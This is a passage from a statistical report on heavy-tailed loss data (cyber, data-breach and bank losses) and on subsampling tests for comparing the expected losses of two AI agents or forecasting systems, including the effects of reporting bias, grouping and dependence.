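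### Losses from cyberattacks, data breaches and banking

Researchers have large enough samples for some older kinds of loss. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, analysed losses that individuals and companies reported to the French Gendarmerie, which polices mainly rural and suburban areas. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, used a commercial collection of 132,126 cyber events, mostly in the United States. Only 3,792 had both a dollar loss and the company details the analysis required.

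Banks also record operational losses, which result from failed processes, systems or staff and from outside events such as fraud. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) summarizes Marco Moscadelli's 2004 estimates for banks and estimates for cyber incidents by Martin Eling and Jan Wirfs, who took their cases from a database of operational losses. *Modelling Extremal Dependence for Operational Risk by a Bipartite Graph* (2019) covers Italian banks. In *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) measured data breaches by the number of people whose personal records were lost.

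| Losses | Source | Sample | Estimated κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber complaints in France | Dacorogna and colleagues | 60,985 losses | 1.24 |
| Cyber losses, mainly US companies | Malavasi and colleagues | 3,792 losses | mostly below 0.5 |
| Cyber incidents in an operational-loss database | Eling and Wirfs | 1,579 losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Operational losses of banks | Moscadelli | 8 business lines | 0.7 to 1.2 |
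| Operational losses of Italian banks | *Modelling Extremal Dependence for Operational Risk by a Bipartite Graph* | weekly totals, 7 types of event | 1.63 |
| Personal records lost per data breach | Maillart and Sornette | not in money | 0.7 ± 0.1 |

All the tail index estimates for financial losses are below 2, which implies infinite variance. The researchers disagree about whether the mean is finite. Six of Moscadelli's eight business lines had an index below 1, which implies an infinite mean, but only two were significantly below 1. The Italian figure is clearly higher, and its use of weekly totals should not explain the gap. A week's total is extreme mainly when one of its losses is, so adding losses normally leaves the index unchanged.

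The lowest estimates, those for US companies, look too low. Malavasi and colleagues summarize Hill estimates across many thresholds, and an estimate with a low threshold partly measures the spread of ordinary losses. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2022) uses the same data and gives figures that allow a rough check. A quarter of the 1,027 losses in finance and insurance were above $1.39 million. If κ were 0.5 above that level, the largest loss would typically be nearly $200 billion, but it was $460 million. In each of the seven industries with the most losses, the largest loss suggests a κ between about 0.6 and 1 (own calculation).

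Peters and colleagues found that the estimates changed greatly with the choice of estimator, and also changed with how many of the largest losses were left out. Leaving some out can be sensible, since a company may announce an enormous loss that never fully materializes, but the largest losses are also the main evidence about the tail.

The choice of method matters in the French data too. Dacorogna and colleagues obtained a κ of 1.24 by fitting a model to the whole distribution, while the Hill estimator with the same threshold gives 1.04. Their published 95% interval for the Hill estimate corresponds to a κ between 0.73 and 1.82. With roughly 2,000 losses above the threshold, the standard formula gives a much narrower interval, from 1.00 to 1.09 (own calculation), but both intervals exclude 2.

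For data breaches, the tail of the financial losses depends on how cost grows with the number of records. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) cites two estimates. Cost grew as the number of records to the power 0.76 for breaches of moderate size, but to the power 0.3 in a sample that included larger breaches. Dividing the tail index for records by this power gives the tail index for cost, which is about 0.9 with the first estimate and 2.3 with the second (own calculation). Large breaches matter more for the tail, which favors the second estimate, so the cost of data breaches could have finite variance. The calculation ignores differences in cost between breaches of the same size, and these differences could make the tail heavier.

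### Could a distribution with finite variance look the same?

*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) cautions that nobody can be certain a real dataset comes from a distribution with an infinite mean. The same is true of infinite variance, because a sample contains no information about losses far beyond its largest value.

The most common alternative to a power law is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss is normally distributed. Its variance is always finite, but its tail can resemble a power law over a wide range. Dacorogna and colleagues fitted a lognormal curve to the ordinary losses in the French data. If all the losses followed that curve, the Hill estimate would still be about 1.6 for the largest 3.4% of losses. It would rise to about 2.3 for the largest 0.1%, whereas under a true power law it would stay roughly constant as the threshold rose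 (own calculation). The tail of the French data is close to a straight line on a log-log plot, as a power law would be.

The distinction may have little practical importance for the Diebold–Mariano test. The lognormal curve in this example has a skewness of about 40. Under the rule of thumb that Kohavi and colleagues proposed for website experiments, an evaluator would need about 560,000 losses before relying on the standard critical values (own calculation). A company whose agents cause a few hundred losses a year will never collect that many.

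### How reporting distorts the tail

Incident collections contain only reported losses, and larger losses attract more attention. Suppose the probability that a loss of size x is reported grows as x^δ. The true frequency of losses near x falls as x^(−κ−1), so the frequency of reported losses falls as x^(−(κ−δ)−1), a power law with index κ − δ. The collection therefore appears to have a heavier tail than the losses themselves.

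For example, if δ is 0.5, a loss 100 times as large is 10 times as likely to appear. A true index of 2.2, which implies finite variance, then looks like 1.7, which implies infinite variance. Collecting more reports would not correct the error, because they would pass through the same filter.

The probability of reporting cannot exceed 1, so the distortion ends at the loss size where all losses are reported. If 1% of $1,000 losses are reported and δ is 0.5, that size is $10 million (own calculation). Reported losses above it follow the true index, but few AI incidents are known to have cost so much. A fixed minimum, such as the $100,000 cut-off in Eling and Wirfs's data, does not distort the index if the analyst estimates it only from losses above that minimum.

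Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection favours dramatic public cases. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* reports that small data breaches are also more likely than large ones to be missing from the databases. But companies also have reasons to hide large losses. Malavasi and colleagues note that many avoid reporting cyber incidents for fear of damaging their reputation. If the largest losses are the most likely to stay secret, δ is negative and the reported tail is too light. Disclosure laws reduce this problem for personal data. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015), which covers 6,422 breaches, credits such laws and freedom-of-information requests with making the US data available.

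Selective reporting alone probably does not explain the low index in the French data. δ would have to be 0.76 to turn a true index of 2 into 1.24. A €1 million loss would then be 33 times as likely to produce a complaint as a €10,000 loss. That would mean at most 3% of people and companies that lose €10,000 complain to the Gendarmerie (own calculation), which seems low for such a large sum.

A further problem is that some agent failures go unnoticed. Trout and colleagues point out that an agent can appear to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results. An agent that slightly overpays thousands of invoices could cost more than one that deletes a database, but only the deletion is likely to make the news.

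### Do agents resemble the companies in these data?

In 137 of Halamish and Tokarev's cases, an AI system caused real-world damage. They divide these into 65 cases of deleted data or code, 30 of disrupted services, 23 of hidden errors in data and the 19 of financial harm. Cyber incidents also cause data loss and service interruptions. For payment agents, the closest comparison is fraud. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* cites work on fraud by managers in which the size of detected frauds follows a power law with an index of 1.

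Other differences could make the tail of agent losses lighter or heavier. Attackers look for valuable targets, while an agent may make a mistake anywhere. A company with good backups can reverse a deletion but cannot recall stolen data. However, an agent can repeat a harmful action hundreds of times before anyone intervenes. The length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, according to Trout and colleagues, so losses from last year's agents may be a poor guide to losses from this year's.

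The most important distinction is whether the losses come from one company or many. Maillart and Sornette attribute the low tail index for data breaches partly to the sizes of organizations, which also follow a power law. Suppose no company can lose more than 1% of its annual revenue in an incident, and that the number of companies with revenue above s falls as 1/s. Losses pooled across all the companies can then have a tail index of 1, even though each company's losses are capped.

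The estimates in the table all come from many companies or from large banks, so they suit an AI developer comparing two models across all its customers better than a single customer comparing them on its own invoices. The tail of that customer's losses depends on the sizes of its invoices, accounts and databases, which may also be very uneven, as the contract values in the smart-contract benchmark were.

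### Limits on what an agent can lose

A payment agent cannot spend more than the balance of its account, and the company can set a lower limit. Halamish and Tokarev found that in every case of financial harm the agent had no spending limit and nothing to stop it from repeating an action. They estimate that budgets and rate limits can turn "a $47,000 incident into a $200 one".

The work by Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky implies that whether a limit makes the test reliable depends on how often losses reach it. If losses above €10,000 follow a power law with the French index of 1.24, about one in seven of them would reach a €50,000 limit, so an evaluator would need about 75 such losses to expect ten at the limit. Only about one in 5,200 would reach a €10 million limit, so the evaluator would need about 52,000 (own calculation). The €50,000 limit therefore removes most of the tail, but the €10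 million limit makes almost no difference in a sample of realistic size.

The limit must also apply to the right quantity. A limit of €5,000 per payment does not cap a week's losses if the agent can make any number of payments, whereas a weekly budget does. Neither limits the cost of deleting a customer database. The cap on that kind of harm depends on what the agent is allowed to access. For instance, a breach cannot expose more records than the organization holds.

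An insurance limit caps what the insurer pays, but the company can still face large losses above it. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* analyses contracts in which the insurer pays the part of a loss above the deductible, up to the policy limit. With a deductible of €10,000 and a limit of €10 million, a €25 million loss would leave the company with €15 million to pay, even if the insurer paid the full €10 million. The company's remaining losses therefore have the same tail index as its losses before insurance. According to Trout and colleagues, current limits on AI policies are in the tens of millions of dollars, and insurers often exclude large outages at AI providers, which could affect many customers at once.

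Bankruptcy caps what a company's owners can lose, but not the harm to its customers or the public. An evaluator who counts only the company's losses will therefore see a lighter tail than one who counts everyone's.

### How strong is the case for infinite variance?

When losses are pooled across many companies, the largest possible loss is usually far above any loss in the sample. The estimates of κ come from different countries, industries and methods. Apart from those that rely on an uncertain conversion of data breaches into money, all are below 2. An AI developer or insurer comparing agents across many customers should therefore assume that the variance is effectively infinite until its own data show otherwise.

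The case for heavy tails is weak for a single company whose agents can only make payments within a tight budget. Many agents fall between these extremes. A spending limit doesn't cap the damage a coding agent can do with access to a production database, but the company may know roughly what losing that database would cost. If that cost is many times the typical loss and no such incident occurred in the trial, the company has little reason to trust the standard critical values, whatever the true tail index.

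None of these datasets compares two systems, so they provide no estimate of the tail balance, p+. That balance matters because infinite variance distorts the test badly only when the tails are asymmetric. An evaluator would need both agents' large losses on the same work to estimate the balance, and no public collection contains them.

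## How does subsampling set critical values, and how well does it do?

The standard critical values assume that the test statistic is normally distributed across repeated trials. Subsampling instead estimates the statistic's distribution from the sample. An evaluator with 1,000 loss differentials has only one sample of that length, but it contains 954 overlapping stretches of 47. Computing the statistic on each stretch shows how much it varies in short samples. If its distribution is about the same at a length of 47 as at 1,000, the evaluator can take the critical values from the short stretches.

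Dimitris Politis, Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf set out the general theory in their 1999 book *Subsampling*. Subsampling needs no estimate of the tail index, the tail balance or the long-run variance, because these affect the short stretches and the full sample in the same way. A common alternative, the stationary bootstrap, builds artificial series from randomly chosen pieces of the data. Yamashita points out that the bootstrap's usual justification, like that of the normal critical values, requires more than two finite moments.

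### The algorithm

Frederiksen and colleagues give the following procedure for a two-sided 5% test:

1. Divide the sum of the n differentials by the square root of the sum of their squares. This ratio is the test statistic, T.
2. Set the block length b to 1.5√n, rounded down.
3. Compute the same ratio for every block of b consecutive differentials, starting with observations 1 to b, then 2 to b + 1, and so on. This gives n − b + 1 block statistics.
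4. Sort the block statistics and take their 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles as the critical values.
5. Reject equal expected losses if T lies outside the critical values.

For the ten weekly invoice differentials, T is 30/√208, or 2.08. The block length is 4, and the statistics for the seven blocks are 1.69, 0.93, 0, −0.53, 0.57, 1.46 and 1.73. With so few blocks, the critical values are the lowest and highest of these, −0.53 and 1.73, so the test rejects because 2.08 is above 1.73 (own calculation). Seven blocks are too few to rely on, but one limit in this example also matters in larger samples. The statistic for b observations can never exceed √b, which is 2 for a block of 4, while T for all ten weeks can reach √10, or 3.16.

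Unlike the Diebold–Mariano statistic, T does not correct for serial correlation. If correlation makes the long-run variance three times the ordinary variance, the standard deviation of T is √3 times what it would be for independent data, and the correct critical values in a large sample with finite variance are about ±3.4 (own calculation). The block statistics vary more for the same reason, so their quantiles widen without anyone having to choose a number of lags.

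### What the validity theorem requires

The theorem of Frederiksen and colleagues covers two kinds of stationary, mixing series. One has finite variance and meets the conditions of Ibragimov's central limit theorem. The other has a power-law tail with κ between 1 and 2 and meets the anti-clustering condition. In the infinite-variance case, the limiting distribution must also have no jumps near the critical values, a requirement that the autoregressive model in their simulations meets.

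The block length must grow indefinitely, but more slowly than the sample. As blocks get longer, the distribution of the block statistics gets closer to its limiting distribution. As each block becomes a smaller share of the sample, most pairs of blocks lie far apart and are nearly independent, so the quantiles of the block statistics vary less by chance. Under these conditions, the false rejection rate approaches 5% when the expected losses are equal, and power approaches 100% when they differ.

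Kokoszka and Wolf's 2004 proof excluded most linear time-series models, so the new theorem applies to considerably more kinds of data. But the theorem still doesn't give a sample size at which the false rejection rate is close to 5%.

### False rejections in simulations

Frederiksen and colleagues applied the algorithm to the simulated autoregressive series on which the Diebold–Mariano test had rejected a true null hypothesis up to 72% of the time. The table gives the subsampling test's false rejection rates.

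| κ | Symmetric tails, n = 1,000 | Symmetric tails, n = 100,000 | p+ = 0.9, n = 1,000 | p+ = 0.9, n = 10,000 | p+ = 0.9, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7.3% | 5.2% | 50.4% | 31.2% | 15.1% |
| 1.3 | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.3% | 8.1% | 6.0% |
| 1.5 | 5.7% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| 1.7 | 5.0% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 4.8% | 4.3% |
| 1.9 | 4.5% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 3.6% | 4.0% |

At κ = 1.5, subsampling largely solves the problem. At κ = 1.1 with asymmetric tails, it still rejects half the time with 1,000 observations, falling to 15% with 100,000. The Diebold–Mariano test's rejection rate barely changes as the sample grows.

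The limit on the block statistics helps explain the poor result at κ = 1.1. In these simulations, the mean of the limiting distribution of T is about −8.2 when p+ is 0.9. But the statistic from a block of 47 observations cannot fall below −6.9, so the lower critical value is too close to zero. With 100,000 observations, each block has 474 observations and its statistic can fall as low as −21.8 (own calculation).

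### How long should the blocks be?

Longer blocks relax that limit, but fewer of them fit in the sample. A sample of 1,000 tasks contains 954 overlapping blocks of 47, but neighbouring blocks share most of their data, and only 21 blocks fit without overlapping. The lowest 2.5% of the block statistics come from 24 blocks, which could all lie within one run of 70 tasks. If the block length were doubled, only ten blocks would fit without overlapping (own calculation).

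The theorem barely narrows the choice of b, since it allows b to grow like √n or almost as fast as n. Frederiksen and colleagues chose 1.5√n because it is simple and similar to lengths used in earlier work, and their simulations suggest it performs reasonably well for most tail indices.

Politis, Romano and Wolf describe two other approaches. An analyst willing to assume a model for the data can simulate from it and pick the length that works best. The minimum volatility method needs no such model, but the analyst has to choose a range of lengths to try, and then picks one around which the results change least. Yamashita proposes a formula that sets the range from estimates of the tail index and skewness, assuming the differentials have a stable distribution. But estimating the tail index is one of the difficulties that subsampling was meant to avoid.

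### How much power does the test lose?

When the expected losses differ, both T and the block statistics tend to move away from zero. The test has power because T moves further, by a factor of roughly √(n/b) if the variance is finite and (n/b)^(1 − 1/κ) if it is infinite. With 1,000 observations, the factor is 4.6 for finite variance, 2.8 for κ = 1.5 and only 1.3 for κ = 1.1 (own calculation). This fits the simulations by Frederiksen and colleagues, in which power rose slowly with the sample size when κ was close to 1.

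They also compared the two tests on data with finite variance, where the standard critical values are valid in large samples. The simulated noise followed Student's t distributions with a tail index κ above 2, either symmetric or skewed so that p+ was 0.9. When κ was 2.1 or 2.5, the Diebold–Mariano test rejected more often than subsampling with symmetric tails and less often with skewed tails. When κ was 3 or higher, the two tests had similar power, especially with 5,000 observations.

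Subsampling therefore loses little power when the variance is finite and the sample is large. The comparison does not adjust for false rejections, so some of the Diebold–Mariano test's advantage with symmetric tails may arise because it rejects too often in these serially correlated series.

### The exchange-rate application

Frederiksen and colleagues tested the method on forecasts of currency risk. Each forecast estimated the level that the daily change in the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar would fall below on only 5% of days. The loss was 5% of the gap between the forecast and the actual change when the actual change was higher, and 95% of the gap when it was lower.

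They compared ten methods. Three used the 5% quantile of returns over the previous 125, 250 or 500 days. Four used GARCH models, in which today's volatility depends on recent returns and recent volatility, and the other three used related models. They estimated the models' parameters on data from the 1990s and kept them fixed. The comparison covered 6,333 days from 2000 to 2025, excluding days when the exchange rate did not change.

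G-FZ, one of the GARCH models, was significantly better than each of the other nine methods in the Diebold–Mariano test. Against the 500-day window, the statistic was 3.76, far above the critical value of 1.96. On the same differentials, T was 5.23, which lies between the subsampling critical values of −2.09 and 6.29, so the subsampling test did not reject. G-FZ was also not significantly better than the 125-day or 250-day window in the subsampling test.

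The same pattern holds for the other models. Of the 21 comparisons between a simple window and a model, the Diebold–Mariano test rejects equal accuracy in 12, and the model wins 11 of those. The subsampling test rejects in only one, in favor of the 125-day window (own count from the published results). But subsampling can also reject when the Diebold–Mariano test does not. For one pair of models, the Diebold–Mariano statistic was 1.80, just short of significance, while T was 2.02, above its upper critical value of 1.63.

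Frederiksen and colleagues put the tail index of the loss differential between the 500-day window and G-FZ at about 1.5. They estimated the tail balance from the 1% of days with the largest differentials in either direction. The 500-day window had the higher loss on about 86% of those days, so p+ is about 0.86. In their simulations with similar tails and 5,000 observations, subsampling falsely rejected 5.8% of the time and the Diebold–Mariano test 17.2%, which is a good reason to prefer the subsampling result.

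The lopsidedness of the critical values is harder to explain. Frederiksen and colleagues attribute it to the skewed tails. However, their theory implies that when most of the extreme differentials are positive, T has a negative mean under the null hypothesis, so the lower critical value should be the one far from zero, but here the upper one is. If G-FZ really is better, that would push the block statistics upward, because the algorithm does not subtract the sample mean from the data. Long periods in which the window did slightly worse almost every day would also push them upward. This might happen after a crisis whose returns remained in the window for 500 days.

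The upper critical value may also depend on very little of the data. It comes from the highest 155 of 6,215 block statistics, and if those 119-day blocks are consecutive, they cover only 273 trading days (own calculation). The application shows that the standard test overstated the evidence for G-FZ, but not that the simple windows are as accurate as G-FZ.

### Incidents that are missing from the sample

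Subsampling works for power-law data because a short block resembles a scaled-down version of the whole sample. Its largest losses are smaller, but they dominate the block's total in much the same way. This resemblance is lost when the harm comes from a disaster of fixed size that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, because short blocks don't contain smaller versions of it.

Suppose every differential equals the same positive amount, c. The sum over a block is bc and the root of the sum of squares is c√b, so every block statistic is √b. The full-sample statistic is √n, so the test rejects for any block length b smaller than n.

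This is almost exactly what happens in the earlier example of agent A, which loses about $1,000 on every task, and agent B, which has a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 million. In the 90.5% of 1,000-task trials without a large loss, the blocks give about 6.8 and the full sample gives 31.5, so the test finds B cheaper although the expected losses are equal. (All figures in the rest of this part are own calculations.)

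Longer trials do not quickly solve the problem. The table gives false rejection rates for the Diebold–Mariano test and two versions of subsampling. The equal-tailed version is the algorithm above. The symmetric version, which Frederiksen and colleagues mention as an alternative, compares the absolute value of T with the 95% quantile of the block statistics' absolute values.

| Tasks | Expected large losses | Block length | Diebold–Mariano | Equal-tailed subsampling | Symmetric subsampling |
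|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 47 | 90.5% | 91% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 150 | 36.8% | 82% | 36.8% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 474 | 7.4% | 21% | almost never |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,500 | 5.5% | 20% | almost never |

The equal-tailed version can reject even when the sample average is correct. If exactly one large loss occurs in 10,000 tasks, the average differential is almost exactly zero, so T is close to zero. Only 1.5% of the blocks contain that loss, and the statistic is about 12.2 in all the others. Both critical values are therefore about 12.2, and the test rejects because T is below the lower one.

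Even with a million tasks, blocks contain only 0.15 large losses on average. The lower critical value is about −0.85, and the test falsely finds B more harmful whenever at least 109 large losses occur instead of the expected 100. The trial would need 4.4 billion tasks for an average block to contain ten large losses.

The symmetric version avoids most of these false rejections but has very little power. If B lost $10 million on 1 task in 1,000, its expected loss would be ten times A's, yet the test would almost never detect this in a trial of a million tasks. More than a fifth of the blocks would contain no large loss, so the critical value would be about 38.5. T would be about −28.5, which is too small in absolute value to reject.

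Harm scores can also be zero for both systems on most tasks. Many blocks then contain only zeros, and their statistic is 0/0, which is undefined. Suppose that on each task, two agents each have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a large loss of the same size, and otherwise lose nothing. In a trial of 1,000 tasks, the Diebold–Mariano test falsely rejects about 1.4% of the time. Subsampling falsely rejects about 20% of the time, whether the evaluator counts the undefined blocks as zero or leaves them out. It usually rejects when one agent has two losses and the other has none, because T is then 1.41 and the upper critical value is 1.

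An evaluator should check how many severe incidents a typical block contains before trusting subsampled critical values. If most blocks contain none, subsampling can be less reliable than the standard Diebold–Mariano test.

### Undefined means and more than two systems

When κ is below 1, neither T nor the block statistics grow with the sample size, so the subsampling test rejects about 5% of the time in large samples. Frederiksen and colleagues' modified statistic is T multiplied by the average absolute differential. They compute it for the full sample and for each block, and reject if its absolute value for the full sample exceeds the 95% quantile of the absolute block values.

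The modified test needs more than 1,000 observations. At κ = 0.1, its rejection rate rose from 8% with 1,000 observations to 74% with 2,000. Block length probably explains the increase. A block that contains the largest value has a higher modified statistic than the full sample, because it averages the absolute differentials over fewer observations. With 1,000 observations, 4.9% of blocks contain the largest value, and serial correlation makes the next few observations large enough to raise the share of blocks with such high statistics above 5%. The critical value is then usually too high for the test to reject. With 2,000 observations, that share is only about 3.7% (own calculation).

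To compare several systems, Frederiksen and colleagues adapt Peter Hansen's 2005 test for superior predictive ability. The null hypothesis is that no competitor has a lower expected loss than a chosen benchmark system. For each competitor, the analyst adds up the benchmark's loss minus the competitor's and divides the total by a measure of spread that all the comparisons share. The test statistic is the largest of these ratios, or zero if all are negative, and subsampling again supplies the critical value. Frederiksen and colleagues prove the limit theorem for this statistic but report no simulations of the test.

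The shared denominator can hide a real improvement. Suppose one competitor saves €100 on each of 1,000 tasks, while another matches the benchmark except for a single €1 million loss. The first competitor's statistic would be 31.6 if it were tested alone, but the shared denominator reduces it to 0.1 (own calculation). Giving each competitor its own denominator would avoid this, but nobody has derived the limit theory for competitors with different tail indices.

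### The maximum-subsampling test

Lan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum-Subsampling Test of Equal Predictive Ability*, use subsamples for a different purpose: to avoid estimating the long-run variance, which can be inaccurate in small samples. Their test draws subsamples at random from the whole series instead of using consecutive observations. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026) explain in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* that randomly chosen observations are usually far apart and therefore nearly independent, so the ordinary sample variance is enough to standardize each subsample.

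The test statistic is a maximum over the subsamples. Under the null hypothesis, its distribution approaches a type I extreme value (Gumbel) distribution. The critical values come from this limiting distribution, whereas the algorithm of Frederiksen and colleagues computes them from the data.

Lan and colleagues assume that the loss differentials are covariance stationary, meaning that their mean, variance and autocovariances are finite and do not change over time. Their test can therefore help with serial correlation of unknown form, but its theory does not cover differentials with a tail index below 2, whose variance is infinite.

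## Does subsampling survive the dependence and drift of evaluation data?

Subsampling takes its critical values from short stretches of consecutive observations. Frederiksen and colleagues' theorem justifying this method assumes that the observations come in a meaningful order, that those far apart are nearly independent, and that their distribution never changes. But benchmark tasks have no natural order, red-teamers reuse attacks that worked, and companies keep updating their agents. Evaluators can often deal with the first two problems by regrouping the data, but this shrinks the sample. Drift is harder to handle, and there appears to be no proven test for data that both drift and have infinite variance.

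### Tasks with no natural order

Reordering the tasks doesn't change the subsampling statistic T, but it does change the critical values, because it changes which tasks are in the same block.

With 1,000 tasks and blocks of 47, the lower critical value is the 24th lowest of the 954 block statistics. One severe incident enters up to 47 blocks, or 4.9% of them, so it can set a critical value. With 10,000 tasks and blocks of 150, one incident enters at most 150 of the 9,851 blocks, or 1.5%, and the lower critical value is the 247th lowest statistic. Even if those 150 blocks have the lowest statistics, a block without the incident sets the critical value. Above about 3,700 tasks, a single incident can no longer set a critical value (own calculation).

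With two incidents, the test result can depend on how the tasks are shuffled. Suppose agent A costs €1 more than agent B on 9,998 tasks, and B loses €5,000 on each of the other two. The totals are €9,998 and €10,000, so T is almost exactly zero. A block without a large loss has a statistic of 12.2, and a block with one has a statistic of about −0.97. If the two large losses are far apart in the list, about 300 blocks contain one of them. The critical values are then −0.97 and 12.2, and the test does not reject. If the losses are close together, or one is near either end of the list, fewer than 247 blocks contain one. Both critical values are then 12.2, and the test rejects in A's favour, even though A's total is only €2 lower. This happens in about 6% of shuffles (own calculation).

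An evaluator can remove this luck and make the result reproducible by computing the statistic on many random subsets of 150 tasks instead of on consecutive blocks. *On the Asymptotic Theory of Subsampling*, by Politis, Romano and Wolf (2001), shows that the general method applies to independent observations as well as to time series. In the example, about 3% of random subsets contain at least one large loss, so the test does not reject, whatever the order of the tasks. With only one large loss, the share would be 1.5%, too small for either critical value to reflect that loss. Random subsets also cannot make up for incidents missing from the data.

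### Subsampling whole groups

Random subsets are safe only if tasks are independent, because shuffling grouped tasks hides their dependence. In an earlier example, a red team made 100 attempts with each of 20 kinds of attack, and one kind caused 50 equally severe incidents in one system. The test statistic T is √50, or about 7.1. If the evaluator shuffles the 2,000 attempts, a block of 67 contains one or two incidents on average, and the upper critical value is about 2, so the test rejects easily.

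Keeping the attempts in order by kind of attack helps, but not enough. If the 50 incidents are evenly spread among the 100 attempts of their kind, the upper critical value rises to about 5.5, still below 7.1 (own calculation). The blocks are shorter than the groups, so they cannot capture how much the results vary between kinds of attack.

The evaluator can instead add up the differentials for each kind of attack and subsample the 20 totals. T is then 1, because only one total differs from zero. Every subset that includes this total also has a statistic of 1, so the test does not reject. This agrees with the clustered standard error, which gave 1.03. But the evaluator then has 20 observations instead of 2,000, and the rule for the block length gives subsets of six. Seventy per cent of those subsets contain no incident, so their statistic is undefined.

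A more familiar method, the bootstrap, would draw 20 kinds of attack with replacement from the 20 in the sample, so some could appear more than once and others not at all. Athreya (1987) showed in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case* that this can fail for independent data with infinite variance, because the bootstrap distribution of the mean remains random however large the sample is. The main reason is the largest observation, which in a large sample is missing from about 37% of the resamples, appears once in another 37% and more than once in the rest (own calculation). The resampled means therefore depend heavily on its size.

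Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2011) explain in *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case* that drawing fewer groups than the sample contains avoids the inconsistency, but that the resulting confidence intervals, like those from subsampling, can be very wide.

Tasks built from the same template, or run in the same simulated environment, can be grouped in the same way. Grouping by judge doesn't work if one language model scores every task, because all the tasks would fall into one group. If that model underrates the worst incidents, it does so throughout the data, so the test compares harm as the model scores it, and dividing the data into blocks or groups can't reveal the error.

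### Red-teamers who build on earlier successes

A good red-teamer rewords attacks that work and tries them again, so later observations depend on earlier ones. This finds failures efficiently, but it can violate the mixing condition, which requires dependence to fade as observations get further apart.

In a simple model, one family of attacks always harms only system A and another always harms only system B, with equal severity. The red-teamer starts with one success from each family, then chooses the family of each later attack with probability proportional to that family's past successes. By symmetry, the two systems have the same expected loss. But the early choices have a lasting effect, and the final share of attacks that harm A is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, however long the exercise lasts.

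After 1,000 attempts, a paired t-test would find a significant difference in about 94% of such exercises, and subsampling would find one in about 92% (own calculation). The Diebold–Mariano test's allowance for serial correlation would not help, because within any one exercise the attempts look like independent draws with a fixed share of harm to A. Only a second exercise, started afresh, would show how much that share can vary.

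Real red-teamers also explore, so this model exaggerates the dependence. But it shows that the number of independent observations can be closer to the number of red-team exercises than to the number of attempts. To compare two systems, an evaluator could draw up a list of attacks before testing and use the same list on both. The evaluator could still use adaptive attacks to find new failures, but would leave their results out of the comparison.

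### One defect in many deployments

Software defects create a similar problem in deployment data. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so one faulty model could cause losses for many customers at once. Some of these losses may cancel in the loss differential if agents A and B use the same model. If they use different models, a defect in one model affects only the agent that uses it, so every resulting loss moves the differential in the same direction.

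Suppose an insurer compares A and B across many customers and lists one loss differential per customer. Frederiksen and colleagues' anti-clustering condition implies that the sum

n × [P(d₀ and dₖ are both extreme) + P(d₀ and dₖ₊₁ are both extreme) + … + P(d₀ and dᵣ are both extreme)]

must become negligible as n grows and then k grows. "Extreme" means above a threshold that about one observation in the sample exceeds, so the probability that d₀ is extreme is about 1/n. The distance r also grows with the sample, though more slowly than n.

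If a defect causes extreme losses for only the next 20 customers on the list, every term is negligible once k is above 20, and the condition holds. If it instead causes them for a fixed share s of all customers, then given one extreme loss, another customer's loss is extreme with probability s, however far down the list. The sum is about s × (r − k), which grows without limit, so the condition fails (own calculation).

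Adding up the losses by week can restore independence, because a defect that lasts one week then affects only one observation. Suppose A and B have equal losses for a year, except that one defect costs 200 of A's customers €10,000 each in a single week. Treating these losses as 200 independent incidents, although they share one cause, gives a test statistic of about 14. The 52 weekly totals give exactly 1 (own calculation).

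### Dependence that fades slowly

Weekly totals can also stay correlated for a long time, for example when a fraud campaign lasts for months. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2025) studies how the Diebold–Mariano test behaves in such cases.

They simulated a variable that depended partly on a persistent factor. Each value of the factor was a fraction φ of its previous value plus new noise. One forecast used the factor but ignored the variable's constant average, and the other used the average but ignored the factor. The loss differential therefore contained the squared factor, which has a correlation of φ² between neighbouring periods. The table gives results for 100 periods and a variance estimate with few lags. The critical values were already larger than ±1.96 to allow for error in that estimate.

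| φ | Time for the correlation in the persistent part of the differential to halve (own calculation) | Rejects when expected losses are equal | Rejects when they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no persistence | 4.7% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 periods | 5.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.75 | 1.2 periods | 9.8% | 33.6% |
| 0.9 | 3.3 periods | 25.9% | 22.1% |
| 0.99 | 34 periods | 76.0% | 75.5% |

At φ = 0.9, the test rejected slightly less often when there was a real difference than when there was none. At 0.99, it rejected about three quarters of the time in both cases, so a rejection was almost no evidence of a real difference. Part of the power loss comes from the simulation's design, which also makes the differential more variable as φ rises. Still, a disturbance that halves every three or four weeks is quite plausible for an AI agent, and 100 weeks is nearly two years of data.

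Using far more lags reduced the false rejections but also the power. With as many lags as the sample allows, the test rejected a true null hypothesis 13.6% of the time at φ = 0.9 and detected the real difference only 8.4% of the time.

Coroneo and Iacone also compared inflation forecasts for the euro area over 44 quarters. One quarter ahead, a simple statistical model had an average squared error of 0.135, compared with 1.418 for a constant forecast of 2%. The constant forecast's errors persisted for years, and the loss differentials of neighbouring quarters had a correlation of 0.86. With one type of variance estimate, the test statistic ranged from 2.1, which was not significant at the 5% level, to 4.2, depending on a tuning parameter similar to the number of lags. They recommend checking the dependence of the loss differential before using the test, for instance with a unit-root test of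 whether shocks die out.

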